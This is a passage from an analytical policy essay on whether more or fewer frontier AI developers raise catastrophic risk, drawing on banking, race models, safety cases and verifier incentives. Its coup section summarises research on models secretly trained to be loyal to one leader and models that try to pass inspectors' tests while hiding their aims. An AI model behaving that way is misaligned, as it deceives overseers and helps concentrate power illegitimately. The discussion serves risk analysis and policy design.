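Economists have studied competition and risk for much longer in banking. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that American banks had become more likely to fail because increased competition gave them less to lose. A bank that failed would lose its licence, which had been very valuable when competition was limited but became less so as competition increased. Deposit insurance made this worse, because insured depositors had little reason to leave a risky bank.

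Keeley found that large banks with more market power held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that investors considered them safer. An AI developer with a very profitable business might likewise be more careful, since an accident could destroy that business.

Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, showed that competition can either raise or lower the risk that banks fail. More banks mean lower interest rates on loans. Borrowers who pay less interest have less reason to gamble, so fewer of them default. But each bank also earns less from the borrowers who do repay, which leaves it with less money to cover its losses when others default.

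Suppose a bank pays depositors 2%, has no other buffer against losses, and recovers half of each defaulted loan. The loan rates and expected defaults below are invented to show how the two effects can combine.

| Number of banks | Loan rate | Expected defaults | Defaults the bank can survive | Survivable defaults ÷ expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 8% | 13.3% | 1.7 |
| Several | 6% | 3% | 7.1% | 2.4 |
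| Many | 4% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 1.5 |

The bank is safest in the middle row. Going from one bank to several prevents many defaults, but adding more after that prevents few, while the interest income available to cover losses keeps shrinking. Risk therefore falls at first and then rises as banks are added. This result requires that loans do not all fail together. If they did, interest from good loans could never make up for bad ones, and more competition would only make banks safer.

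Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2013) tested this idea on Spanish banks in *How Does Competition Affect Bank Risk-Taking?* They found support for a non-linear relationship like the one in the model when they measured competition by market concentration, but the results for loans fitted Keeley's theory better when they measured it by how far banks could raise prices above costs. Even with good data, the answer depended on whether they measured the structure of the market or the strength of competition within it.

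The U-shape does not carry over directly to AI. Thin profits could well leave developers with less money for safety work, as they leave banks with a smaller cushion against losses. But AI developers have no obvious equivalent of the borrowers who gamble less when rates fall, so the left side of the U would need another explanation, such as a lone developer having no rival to expose its mistakes. In Polborn's race model, by contrast, risk is highest with two competitors.

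### Is it the number of rivals or how close they are?

The Spanish researchers could compare many banks over many years. Frontier AI is closer to a single world market with a few years of history, and too much has changed in those years to isolate the effect of the number of developers near the frontier. Since 2023, more companies have built strong models, but the models have also become more dangerous, the profits at stake have grown and automated testing has improved. Any of these could have changed how long OpenAI spends on testing.

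A better experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could put people in races with one to five companies, keep the payoffs for safe and unsafe choices the same regardless of the number of companies, and randomly give some players a head start. This would separate the effect of an extra rival from the effect of a close one. For real developers, researchers could record how long each model spent in testing, how far behind the nearest rival was at the time, and how many developers were within 90 days. Learning much from these records would take a long time because there are only a few major releases a year.

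For now, it is reasonable to believe that developers take less care when a close rival does, though the direct evidence is thin. The claim that a fifth or sixth developer makes the others less careful has much weaker support. It rests mostly on formal models, an analogy with banks, and the wording of two company policies.

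## What dangers grow when there are fewer developers?

With fewer developers near the frontier, each has fewer peers that could expose, replace or stop it. This matters most if somebody tries to seize power with AI, but it also affects how far a technical flaw spreads and how firmly a government can regulate. A rule that lowers the number of developers may therefore reduce racing but make these other dangers worse.

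### How a few people could seize power

The most detailed account comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They start from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers, officials and workers all have to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Advanced AI could remove this check in roughly five steps:

1. AI systems become better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. By 2030, one company might be able to run millions of copies.
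2. Companies, governments and armies replace many of their people with these systems, partly because their competitors are doing so.
3. A leader gains control of the systems. He might openly make them obey him alone, secretly train them to serve him, or keep the most capable ones for himself.
4. He uses them to take power. He could order military robots to surround the capital, hack another force's robots, secretly build his own, or use superhuman political advice to weaken courts and elections.
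5. Once in power, he needs no human supporters, so nobody can bring him down by withdrawing support.

A coup could succeed without a fully automated army, because a small force can be enough if the rest of the army does not intervene. Sixty troops overthrew the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

The least familiar danger is secret loyalty. A chief executive might tell the company's AI researchers to make the next generation of models loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successor, and eventually a loyal model would run military equipment. Army inspectors might then be too late to catch it, because the model could actively try to pass their tests. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, though in 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered this deception basic and easy to detect.

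The argument depends on somebody at the top being willing to try to seize power, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how common such people are. Some routes also depend on the army giving machines a lot of autonomy, but even if it didn't, a leader could secretly build his own robot force or use AI to weaken courts and elections. Every route requires AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. AI's hacking ability has advanced quickly since then, as OpenAI's concerns about Astra showed.

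### Which steps depend on the number of developers?

Davidson and colleagues think the risk is much higher with a single developer but still serious with several. Some routes to power depend heavily on the number of developers, and others hardly depend on it.

| Route to power | Effect of having fewer developers |
|---|---|
| A president makes military AI obey him alone | Small, because he could demand this from several suppliers |
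| A developer inserts secret loyalties | Large, because fewer outsiders have AI good enough to find them |
| A leader keeps the best AI for himself | Large, because no competitor sells anything similar |
| Someone hacks the army's robots | Large if most of them share the same weaknesses |
| Someone secretly builds a robot army | Large, because this requires a long technical lead |
| A president uses AI to weaken courts and elections | Moderate, because his opponents may lack equally good advice |

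Several of these routes depend on the size of the leader's advantage as well as on N. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone will produce three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. At that speed, nine times the usual, a 90-day lag would represent about 27 months of ordinary progress. The four developers within 90 days of the frontier in December 2026 would then be much less equal than they look now. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if the jump were large enough, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government.

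Access to the newest models can also become concentrated inside each company, even if the number of developers stays the same. Today many employees use these models because they need them for their work. If AI replaces most of those employees, only a few executives might still have access.

### One flaw in many systems

If one developer's model runs customer service, factories and product design across the economy, its mistakes appear in all of them. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, add that an attacker could affect every product built on the model by tampering with its training data.

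Customers may have sensible reasons to rely on the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user but leave society worse off because its failures coincide. For example, suppose three hospitals can share a model that fails on 5% of days, or use three unrelated models that each fail on 8%. Each hospital prefers the shared model. But when it fails, it fails at all three hospitals, so patients have no alternative on 5% of days, compared with about 0.05% if the hospitals used unrelated models.

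This is an argument for more developers only if their models fail at different times, and there is evidence that they often fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

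*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. One reason may be that the models were trained on much of the same internet text.

Under a standard formula, if N forecasters' errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.77, four models are equivalent to 1.21 independent forecasters and two are equivalent to 1.13, so losing half the developers would reduce diversity very little. With a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent number would fall from 2.5 to 1.67.

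The 0.77 probably overstates how similarly the models reason. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even if they all worked separately. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that estimates of excess agreement can change drastically depending on the baseline and the models compared.

These studies also measure honest mistakes, not sabotage. Google has no reason to train its models to secretly serve OpenAI's chief executive. Having several developers may therefore protect against a secret loyalty much better than against a flaw in the training methods they all use.

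Buyers get this protection only if they use different developers' models. An army with five robot suppliers that all design their products with the same AI still depends on one developer. Davidson and colleagues therefore want several AI projects to supply the models that design and control military systems, as well as several companies to sell the equipment.

### Who can check a developer's claims?

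Competitors have commercial reasons to scrutinise one another's safety claims. With only one developer, outside auditors would lack expertise and tools comparable to the developer's. They might have to use the developer's own AI to look for secret loyalties, and that AI could have them too.

But competitors are limited as auditors because they rarely see inside each other's systems. In an auditing experiment described by Davidson and colleagues, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. An independent auditor with full access might therefore find more than three suspicious competitors would. A small group of competitors might also go easy on one another, and Vipra and Korinek warn that companies evaluating each other's models could agree to be lenient.

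A developer can also build checks into its own organisation. Davidson and colleagues suggest the following, among others:

- Different teams write the model's rules, produce the training data and run the training, so that no single team can easily insert a secret loyalty.
- Several people review all the code used in training.
- Staff store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several safe places, which would reveal any later tampering.
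- Employees, auditors and legislators from every major party learn what the most capable internal models can do.

These measures would slow down some research, and a determined leader might remove them. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but think the measures would be harder to remove once they were well established and took few resources to run. They also think a single leader could not remove some protections, such as government oversight.

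Forethought is less confident that internal checks could replace competitors in a merged project. The project's leaders could change its rules, whereas a company can't get rid of its competitors just by deciding to. The two protections also work better together, since other developers can supply auditors with trained staff and AI systems that the suspect company did not build.

### Depending on the company you regulate

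A government that relies on one developer may hesitate to punish it. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a more severe case, in which governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules because they fear foreign competitors, the companies absorb large parts of the economy, and the security services make them partners. The companies can then cut off access to essential software, which Carvalho compares to a strike against a whole country.

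Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme that depends on how easily competitors can catch up. If four developers have similar models, a government can fine one and move its own work to another. Even then, switching could take a long time if officials have built their systems around one model.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, so a government can overrule a leading developer, at least while others are available. A more likely danger with a single developer may be that it and the government become so close that neither wants to expose the other. Forethought's researchers point out that a president could give one project much more attention than each of several.

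An industry with fewer developers may also have more influence over the law. Suppose that weakening an audit rule would save the industry $1 billion, and that a successful lobbying campaign costs $200 million. With ten equal companies, each would save $100 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone. With four, each would save $250 million, so any one of them would pay for it alone.

Real companies can share the cost of lobbying through trade associations, so the difference is smaller. Vipra and Korinek report that Google and Microsoft, neither of which has a monopoly, have already pressed the EU to place duties on businesses that use general-purpose models instead of on the developers. Legislators may also hear less disagreement when there are fewer developers. With several developers, if one tells legislators that a safety test is impossible, they can ask a competitor that already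 runs it.

### Merging four projects into one

Some people want to reduce the number of frontier developers to one. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. The partners would order the next generation of chips together, build a computing cluster and train a frontier model as a pilot. If this went well, they would build a bigger cluster every year or two. Licensed companies could adapt the resulting models and sell access.

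The plan would reduce perhaps four projects to one without banning private frontier training. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership. Other companies would get those chips once the next generation arrived, so they could train smaller models or build on the shared one.

Belfield ranks an allied project against private companies and a project run by one country. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding harmful rivalry, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. It comes second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements. The national project ranks below private companies for preventing misuse, so even on this view, merging projects does not by itself make the abuse of power less likely.

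Allies are supposed to act as a check on the project because they could object or leave. But Belfield expects the US to make the main decisions, and the clusters would probably be on American soil. Leaving would be a weak threat once the project had the best chips. Belfield also wants strong oversight from Congress and the courts. The Manhattan Project is a worrying precedent for this, because its leaders kept its funding secret from Congress and even from the vice president.

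Belfield replies to worries about concentration that power is "already heavily concentrated" in four or five giant companies and their partners. That is a fair point about a fall from twelve developers to four, but a fall from four to one would remove the last outsiders with comparable technology. Rising costs do not make this last step inevitable. Forethought's researchers note that if revenue is more than twice the cost of training, two projects can split the market and both make money.

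### One site to defend or four?

Merging projects could make theft less likely. Suppose each of four developers has a 20% chance of losing its model to a spy. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 59%. A merged project with the same defences would face a 20% risk. Even if extra attention from spies doubled that to 40%, theft would still be less likely than with four developers. But if one method of attack worked equally well against all four, their combined risk would also be only 20%, and merging would help only if it improved the defences.

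A merged project would have more money for security and closer help from the state. But it would be a more attractive target, and spies might start earlier, before its defences were ready. If it became bigger than the separate projects combined, it would also have more staff and buildings to protect. The Manhattan Project was a single, closely guarded programme, yet Klaus Fuchs and several other spies passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

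Much of the security advantage comes from government help, which several developers could also receive. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of the think-tank RAND's five security levels, the one that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. The highest levels could require intrusive background checks, windowless offices and a ban on personal devices. American companies may not exclude foreign staff on their own, but the government could require stricter vetting at all four developers without merging them.

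Having one site also makes sabotage easier. If there are four sites, a thief has to get into only one, but someone trying to stop all frontier development has to disable all four. If each attack independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance of disabling all four is 0.16%, compared with 20% for a single site.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals could rationally attack an American project before it was finished. They add that the people controlling such a system would also gain unprecedented power at home. Belfield hopes that including allies would reassure China, since the members of a joint project would find it harder to plan a surprise attack. But China might still see a threat, because the allies would be on the American side.

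### How much racing would a merger prevent?

A merger would end most racing between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Its effect on racing with China is much less clear. Pooling chips could give the US a longer lead and more time to slow down later. But China might merge its own projects, steal more aggressively or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to pause development when a pause was most needed.

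In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) list three dangers of a US–China race: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. They think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a huge American project meant to win the race could provoke China into racing.

A government might also reduce racing without a merger. In Gan's main race model, three developers under a common rule choose the same slow pace as a single developer would, and they remain competitors who can check one another. This assumes the government can enforce the rule, which may be difficult. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

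People who agree about all of this may still disagree about merging, because they estimate the danger from misaligned AI differently. Forethought's researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Suppose the chance is 10% and a merger would cut it by a fifth, to 8%. If the merger also raised the chance of an equally bad seizure of power by five percentage points, it would do more harm than good. Someone who puts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe at 50% would expect the same merger to cut it to 40%, and should support the merger.

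Some designs would keep some benefits of each approach. Forethought's researchers suggest a central project that does only pre-training and safety testing, while private companies refine its models and compete for customers. This would limit racing over the biggest training runs and give more people access to the results. Alternatively, governments could keep several developers and require the leading one to sell the others the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. That would stop any lead from growing too large, but it would also give spies more places to steal powerful models from.

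## How do strictness and the number of developers combine to change the risk?

A stricter rule can change the risk of catastrophe directly, by changing how dangerous each developer is, and indirectly, by changing how many developers there are. If R is the overall risk, S is stringency and N is the number of developers at a stated lag, then:

dR/dS = ∂R/∂S + (∂R/∂N) × (dN/dS)

The left side is the total change in risk from a small increase in stringency. The first term on the right is the direct effect, the change in risk if N stayed the same. The second term is the indirect effect, the change in risk from one extra developer multiplied by the number of developers the rule adds or removes.

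A well-designed rule should make the direct effect negative. The indirect effect can go either way:

| | If extra developers raise risk | If extra developers lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rule lowers N | Indirect effect lowers risk | Indirect effect raises risk |
| Rule raises N | Indirect effect raises risk | Indirect effect lowers risk |

People who mainly fear racing expect extra developers to raise risk, while people who mainly fear concentrated power expect them to lower it. The two groups can therefore agree that a rule will drive out small developers and still disagree about whether that is good.

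### An example with five developers

Suppose, for illustration, that N is five at a lag of six months, each developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next few years, and these risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is then 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%.

A rule that halves each developer's risk lowers the total from 9.6% to 4.9% if N stays at five. The total falls to 3.0% if compliance costs also cut N to three, and to 7.7% if catch-up raises N to eight. The rule lowers the total in all three cases because halving each developer's risk removes 4.7 percentage points, while the change in N either removes another 1.9 points or adds back 2.8.

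When risks are small and independent, the total is roughly N times the risk from each developer. A rule that halves each risk therefore backfires only if N more than doubles. A weak rule backfires after a much smaller increase in N. Suppose it cuts each developer's risk only from 2% to 1.8%. The total is then 8.7% with five developers, 5.3% with three and 13.5% with eight, so the change in N matters far more than the cut in each developer's risk.

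These figures leave out racing. If eight developers raced harder than five would, and this raised each one's risk from 1% to 1.25%, the total risk would be back at 9.6%.

They also depend on the rule reaching every developer. Suppose two of the five escape it through leakage and each have a 4% risk, perhaps because security is weaker where they moved. Even with the other three at 1% each, the total risk rises to 10.6%, which is higher than with no rule. The rule lowers the total only if the two that escaped stay below about 3.5% each.

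Finally, the example counts only accidents and misuse. If N falls to three and this creates a 6.8% risk of a catastrophic seizure of power, the total returns to 9.6%, erasing the whole gain. An added power risk of only 2% would make the fall in N harmful, because the total is just 1.9 points lower with three developers than with five. Anyone who thinks concentrated power is at least that dangerous should prefer a version of the rule that keeps all five developers.

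### When developers share the same flaws

The risks are unlikely to be fully independent, since developers use similar methods and their models often make the same mistakes. The next table compares independent risks with cases where half or all of each developer's risk comes from flaws that all developers share. A shared flaw bad enough to cause a catastrophe at a careful developer also causes one at a careless developer.

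| Situation | Independent risks | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, five developers at 2% | 9.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Five developers at 1% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Three developers at 1% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Eight developers at 1% | 7.7% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Three at 1%, two that escape at 4% | 10.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% |

The more risk developers share, the less the number of developers affects the total risk. If they share all of it, the total depends only on the least careful developer, so removing more careful ones doesn't reduce it. Leakage also matters more when risk is shared. If two developers escape the rule, the total risk rises by about a tenth when risks are independent, but doubles when they are fully shared.

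A rule that requires every developer to pass the same test can make their risks more alike, because a weakness in that test affects all of them. Requiring a common minimum test and letting developers or verifiers add their own would reduce this problem.

### How the number of developers affects enforcement

The direct effect also depends on N, because a regulator with a fixed budget can inspect each developer less closely when there are more of them. A regulator with 120 inspectors, for example, has 40 per developer if there are three developers, 24 if there are five and 15 if there are eight. If 24 inspectors halve a developer's risk, and 15 achieve a proportionate share of that reduction, each of eight developers has a risk of about 1.4%. The total risk is then 10.5%, so a rule that works well with five developers increases the total risk once catch-up raises N to eight.

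A regulator can avoid this if its resources grow with N. The FRONTIER Act does this partly by making each top-tier developer hire its own verifier, but government officials would still have to supervise the verifiers and read what they write. Under the text of the U.S. House bill, each top-tier developer would normally account for at least seven substantial documents a year: two assessments by its verifier, four summaries of risks from internal use and an annual audit. That makes 21 with three developers and 56 with eight, plus any reports of safety incidents.

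Having more developers also helps the regulator, which can compare them. If only one developer exists, officials cannot tell whether a surprising test result is normal for a model of that kind. With two, they can see a difference but may not know which developer is the exception. A third makes this easier to judge. The benefit probably shrinks quickly after that, and it depends on developers running comparable tests.

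A smaller group of developers can also agree on a standard more easily, because fewer of them might refuse. But they can also agree more easily to resist the regulator, so easier agreement is an advantage only if the standard is good.

These effects suggest that a regulator may do best with a few developers, enough to compare but not too many to inspect. Nobody has measured the best number for AI, but a larger budget for the regulator would raise it.

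### Why safety cases suit a small field

In a safety case, a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Regulators use safety cases in industries such as nuclear power, where an operator may need an approved one before it can run a plant. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) considers how the method could work for AI models.

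A safety case has four parts. The scope states which model the case covers and who may use it. The objectives define "safe enough". In one sketch of a safety case, this means less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The arguments explain why the model meets the objectives, and the evidence, such as test results, supports the arguments. The reviewer assumes the model is unsafe unless the developer makes a convincing case.

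The simplest argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This argument becomes weaker as models improve. OpenAI, for example, could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, so it could not have used this argument about cyberattacks. It would have had to argue that its safeguards were strong enough or that the model would not misuse its abilities. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought that developers did not yet know how to show this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

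Safety cases suit a small field because each one needs individual review. With few developers, compliance costs affect fewer companies, the regulator spends less on enforcement, and reviews are likely to be quicker and more thorough. Specific rules, by contrast, take a lot of work to write but relatively little to check. Suppose that writing and updating a set of rules takes 30 staff-years, checking each developer against them takes one, and reviewing a developer's safety case takes six. Safety cases then take less work with three developers (18 staff-years compared with 33) but more with eight (48 compared with 38).

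In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended starting mainly with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe, because detailed rules could soon become outdated. They wanted regulators to oversee developers closely and urgently build expertise, and they expected rules to become more specific over time. Their advice assumes that officials are better at judging a developer's safety practices than at writing detailed instructions, and that frontier developers can cope with some legal uncertainty.

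The second assumption is much weaker for a start-up, because unpredictable reviews can put off its investors. Requiring safety cases from every developer could therefore help keep the field small, so it makes more sense to require them only from the leading developers and give followers clearer rules.

Safety cases also carry a risk of capture, because reviewing them requires judgement, which leaves room for favours, and because officials may come to depend on the industry for their understanding of what is safe. But Buhl and colleagues note that lobbyists may find it easier to influence general rules than the review of individual cases. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work and that critics think they can give a false sense of security, although most practitioners consider them effective.

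### Why competing verifiers may turn lenient

A developer that chooses its own verifier has a reason to pick a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues call this "opinion shopping" and warn that overly flexible standards will encourage it. The best evidence about how competition affects inspectors comes from car inspections and bond ratings.

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution standards. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete by charging less. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. For each extra rival within 0.2 miles, a garage's pass rate was 0.07 percentage points higher on average. Only 7% of cars failed, so this means about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The estimate was slightly larger after they accounted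 for the cars' age, mileage and model, among other things.

Several details suggest the garages were trying to keep customers. Car owners were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car, and a regular customer could be worth thousands of dollars a year in repairs. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. Competition also had little effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switched garages. New garages, which had few regular customers, were the most likely to become more lenient in response to competition.

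Credit ratings are closer to AI verification because experts judge a complicated risk and the company they rate pays them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this market until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries where Fitch grew quickly with ones where it grew slowly.

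Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less informative. In one comparison, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe when competition was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when competition was high.

Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had simply grown in industries where defaults were harder to predict. If it had, companies' accounts should also have become worse at predicting default, but they did not. One explanation they offer is that competition reduced the agencies' expected future profits, which gave them less reason to protect their reputations. But the finding is open to dispute. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined Fitch's effect and considered the opposing view that agencies do not sacrifice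 their reputations by inflating ratings.

An invented example shows how the two pressures could combine for an AI verifier. Suppose a critical report makes a client 10 percentage points more likely to end a $50 million contract, and the verifier's licence is worth $300 million in future profits. Leniency then saves the verifier $5 million on average, and pays if the chance of losing the licence is below 1.7%. Now suppose more verifiers enter the market. A critical report makes the client 30 points more likely to leave, because the client has more alternatives, and competition reduces the licence's value to $100 million. Leniency now saves $15 million on average, and pays if the chance of losing the licence is below 15%.

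If a verifier serves every developer near the frontier, it may lose a third of its income when one of three leaves, compared with an eighth when one of eight leaves. Having fewer developers could therefore make each one easier to inspect but give it more power over its verifier.

### Can better rules keep verifiers honest?

Fathom argues for a competitive market of verifiers that are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could encourage them to develop better methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate. The FRONTIER Act follows this approach and would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

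The threat of revoking a verifier's licence works best when bad verification leads to visible failures. Bond defaults are rare and may come years after a rating, which is one reason Becker and Milbourn think rating agencies' reputations can be a weak protection. AI catastrophes should be much rarer than defaults, and revoking a licence after a catastrophe would be too late. The government would need to learn from smaller incidents or check some of the verifiers' work itself.

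The bill would also require verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry. It would bar developers from making the annual auditor's pay depend on the audit's result. That ban is sensible, but New York's garages also earned the same fee whether a car passed or failed, and they were lenient because they wanted the customer to come back.

A verifier would also have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Trahan's office. This is the report a developer would least want, so a verifier's fear of losing the client could do the most harm here.

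The government could remove this pressure by assigning verifiers to developers and rotating them. Like the facilities that tested only their own vehicles, the verifiers would then have no customers to lose, but they would also compete less to invent better tests. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would set standards for auditors, inspect them and punish serious violations. Developers could then keep choosing their verifiers, but the body would require yet more experts. New York conducted nearly 7,000 audits of its garages in 2010 and suspended or revoked 175 licences. A regulator with only a few AI verifiers to oversee could examine each one far more closely.

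Verifiers also need to be technically independent. They will probably use AI to read code and look for flaws, and a model may miss the same flaws as the system it is checking. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on AI in professional services, argues that the model reviewing a piece of work should not share weights, training data or a provider with the model that produced it. In the paper's analysis, a better reviewer does not make up for this overlap. EU law does not require this separation. If N fell to one, a verifier might have no comparable model from another provider.

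### When does a race need a rule?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which teams either follow safety precautions or ignore them. Teams that ignore them move s times as fast but risk a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy has been more successful.

Suppose first that a huge prize is close, so the income that teams earn along the way hardly matters. If every team is unsafe, the race ends s times as fast, but each team loses its winnings with probability p. When p is above 1 − 1/s, the teams are better off if they are all safe. But in a race between two teams, safe behaviour spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because a single unsafe team can beat a safe one to the whole prize.

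If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%. This gives three zones:

- If the risk of disaster is above 78%, teams choose safety without a rule.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off being safe but end up unsafe. A rule helps.
- Below 33%, they are better off taking the risk, and a rule that stops them does harm.

With more teams, an unsafe team is more likely to win. The lower limit stays the same, but the upper limit rises. For N teams, the same comparison gives an upper limit of 1 − 1/(s × N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)).

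| Teams in the race | Risks of disaster for which a rule helps |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% to 78% |
| 3 | 33% to 88% |
| 5 | 33% to 94% |
| 8 | 33% to 97% |

A rule is necessary in more situations when there are more developers, so a rule that reduces their number becomes slightly less necessary. But even with three developers, a rule is still necessary in a very wide range of situations, so reducing the number of developers is a poor substitute for regulating those that remain.

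The risk also depends on the kind of rule. In Han and colleagues' model of a short race, a team that regulators catch being unsafe loses its income for that round, which is trivial compared with the prize. Taking away its income from later rounds as well made no difference. They concluded that controlling the speed of development appears essential in such a race. This is a reason to doubt that modest fines, such as California's, would deter a developer that thought it was close to a decisive lead.

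The model supports quite different policies if the prize is far away. Teams then care more about steady income, and the risk of getting caught is usually enough to make them act safely. They may even be too cautious when the risk of disaster is low, and would then be better off with less monitoring. Whether a strict rule looks useful therefore depends partly on how soon developers expect transformative AI.

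A serious limitation is that the model measures welfare by what the teams earn and ignores harm to everyone else. At the 2% risk in the earlier example, a safety rule would reduce welfare by this measure, because being 1.5 times as fast is worth far more to the teams than a 2% chance of losing their winnings. But if a disaster caused public harm worth 100 times the prize, a 2% chance of one would mean an average public loss of two prizes, while the teams would gain less than half a prize from going faster. Counting public harm makes a rule worthwhile at much lower levels of risk.

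In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) changed another assumption of the original model, that every team is equally likely to compete with every other. When they gave a few teams far more connections than the rest, unsafe behaviour became much less common and regulation was less necessary. They suggest that regulators could change a whole industry by acting on an influential minority. This is a fairly weak argument for tiered rules aimed at the leading developers, because the simulations used at least 100 teams, whereas with four developers at the front, nearly all of them compete with each other.

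### Should rivals know how close they are?

Disclosure rules can inform the public and also reveal developers' progress to their rivals. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models how this information affects safety when two states compete to build a dangerous technology and each must trade safety for speed. It extends Armstrong and colleagues' model by adding luck, so the stronger competitor doesn't always win.

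Luck matters less when the race's decisiveness, m, is higher. A competitor that is ahead by x wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mx)). If x is 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning.

When capabilities are revealed, competitors that learn they are far apart have less reason to cut safety, since the result is hardly in doubt, but those that learn they are close may cut it drastically. In the model, openness is safer on average unless the race is very decisive. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness becomes the more dangerous option when m is above about 6.

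They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented some of that rush. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned it was close behind in space and sped up a programme it had neglected.

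The average result is less useful when a regulator already knows roughly how close the developers are. At least four were within 90 days of the frontier in December 2026, and openness is most likely to make a race worse when developers are this close. Close races are more common with more developers, because the average gap between the top two shrinks as more join. Public benchmarks already show much of how close the developers are, so new disclosure rules would matter mainly for unreleased models.

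The model also shows that each competitor benefits less from its own caution if the loser can cause a disaster, as seems likely with AI, because its rival's carelessness may ruin the outcome anyway. If neither side knows its own strength, both sides' choices matter equally, and enmity is 0.9 out of 1, the competitors choose only 55% as much safety as they would if only the winner's choice mattered. This assumes that they were already taking some risk. The weaker incentive for caution is another reason to cover followers as well as leaders, at least with basic safety duties.

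A regulator can learn about developers' progress without telling their rivals. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, developers would send their summaries of internal risks to the government confidentially. If officials also announced large gaps, and only large gaps, to calm the developers involved, developers would soon work out that the race was close whenever officials said nothing.

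## Can developers coordinate on safety without becoming a cartel?

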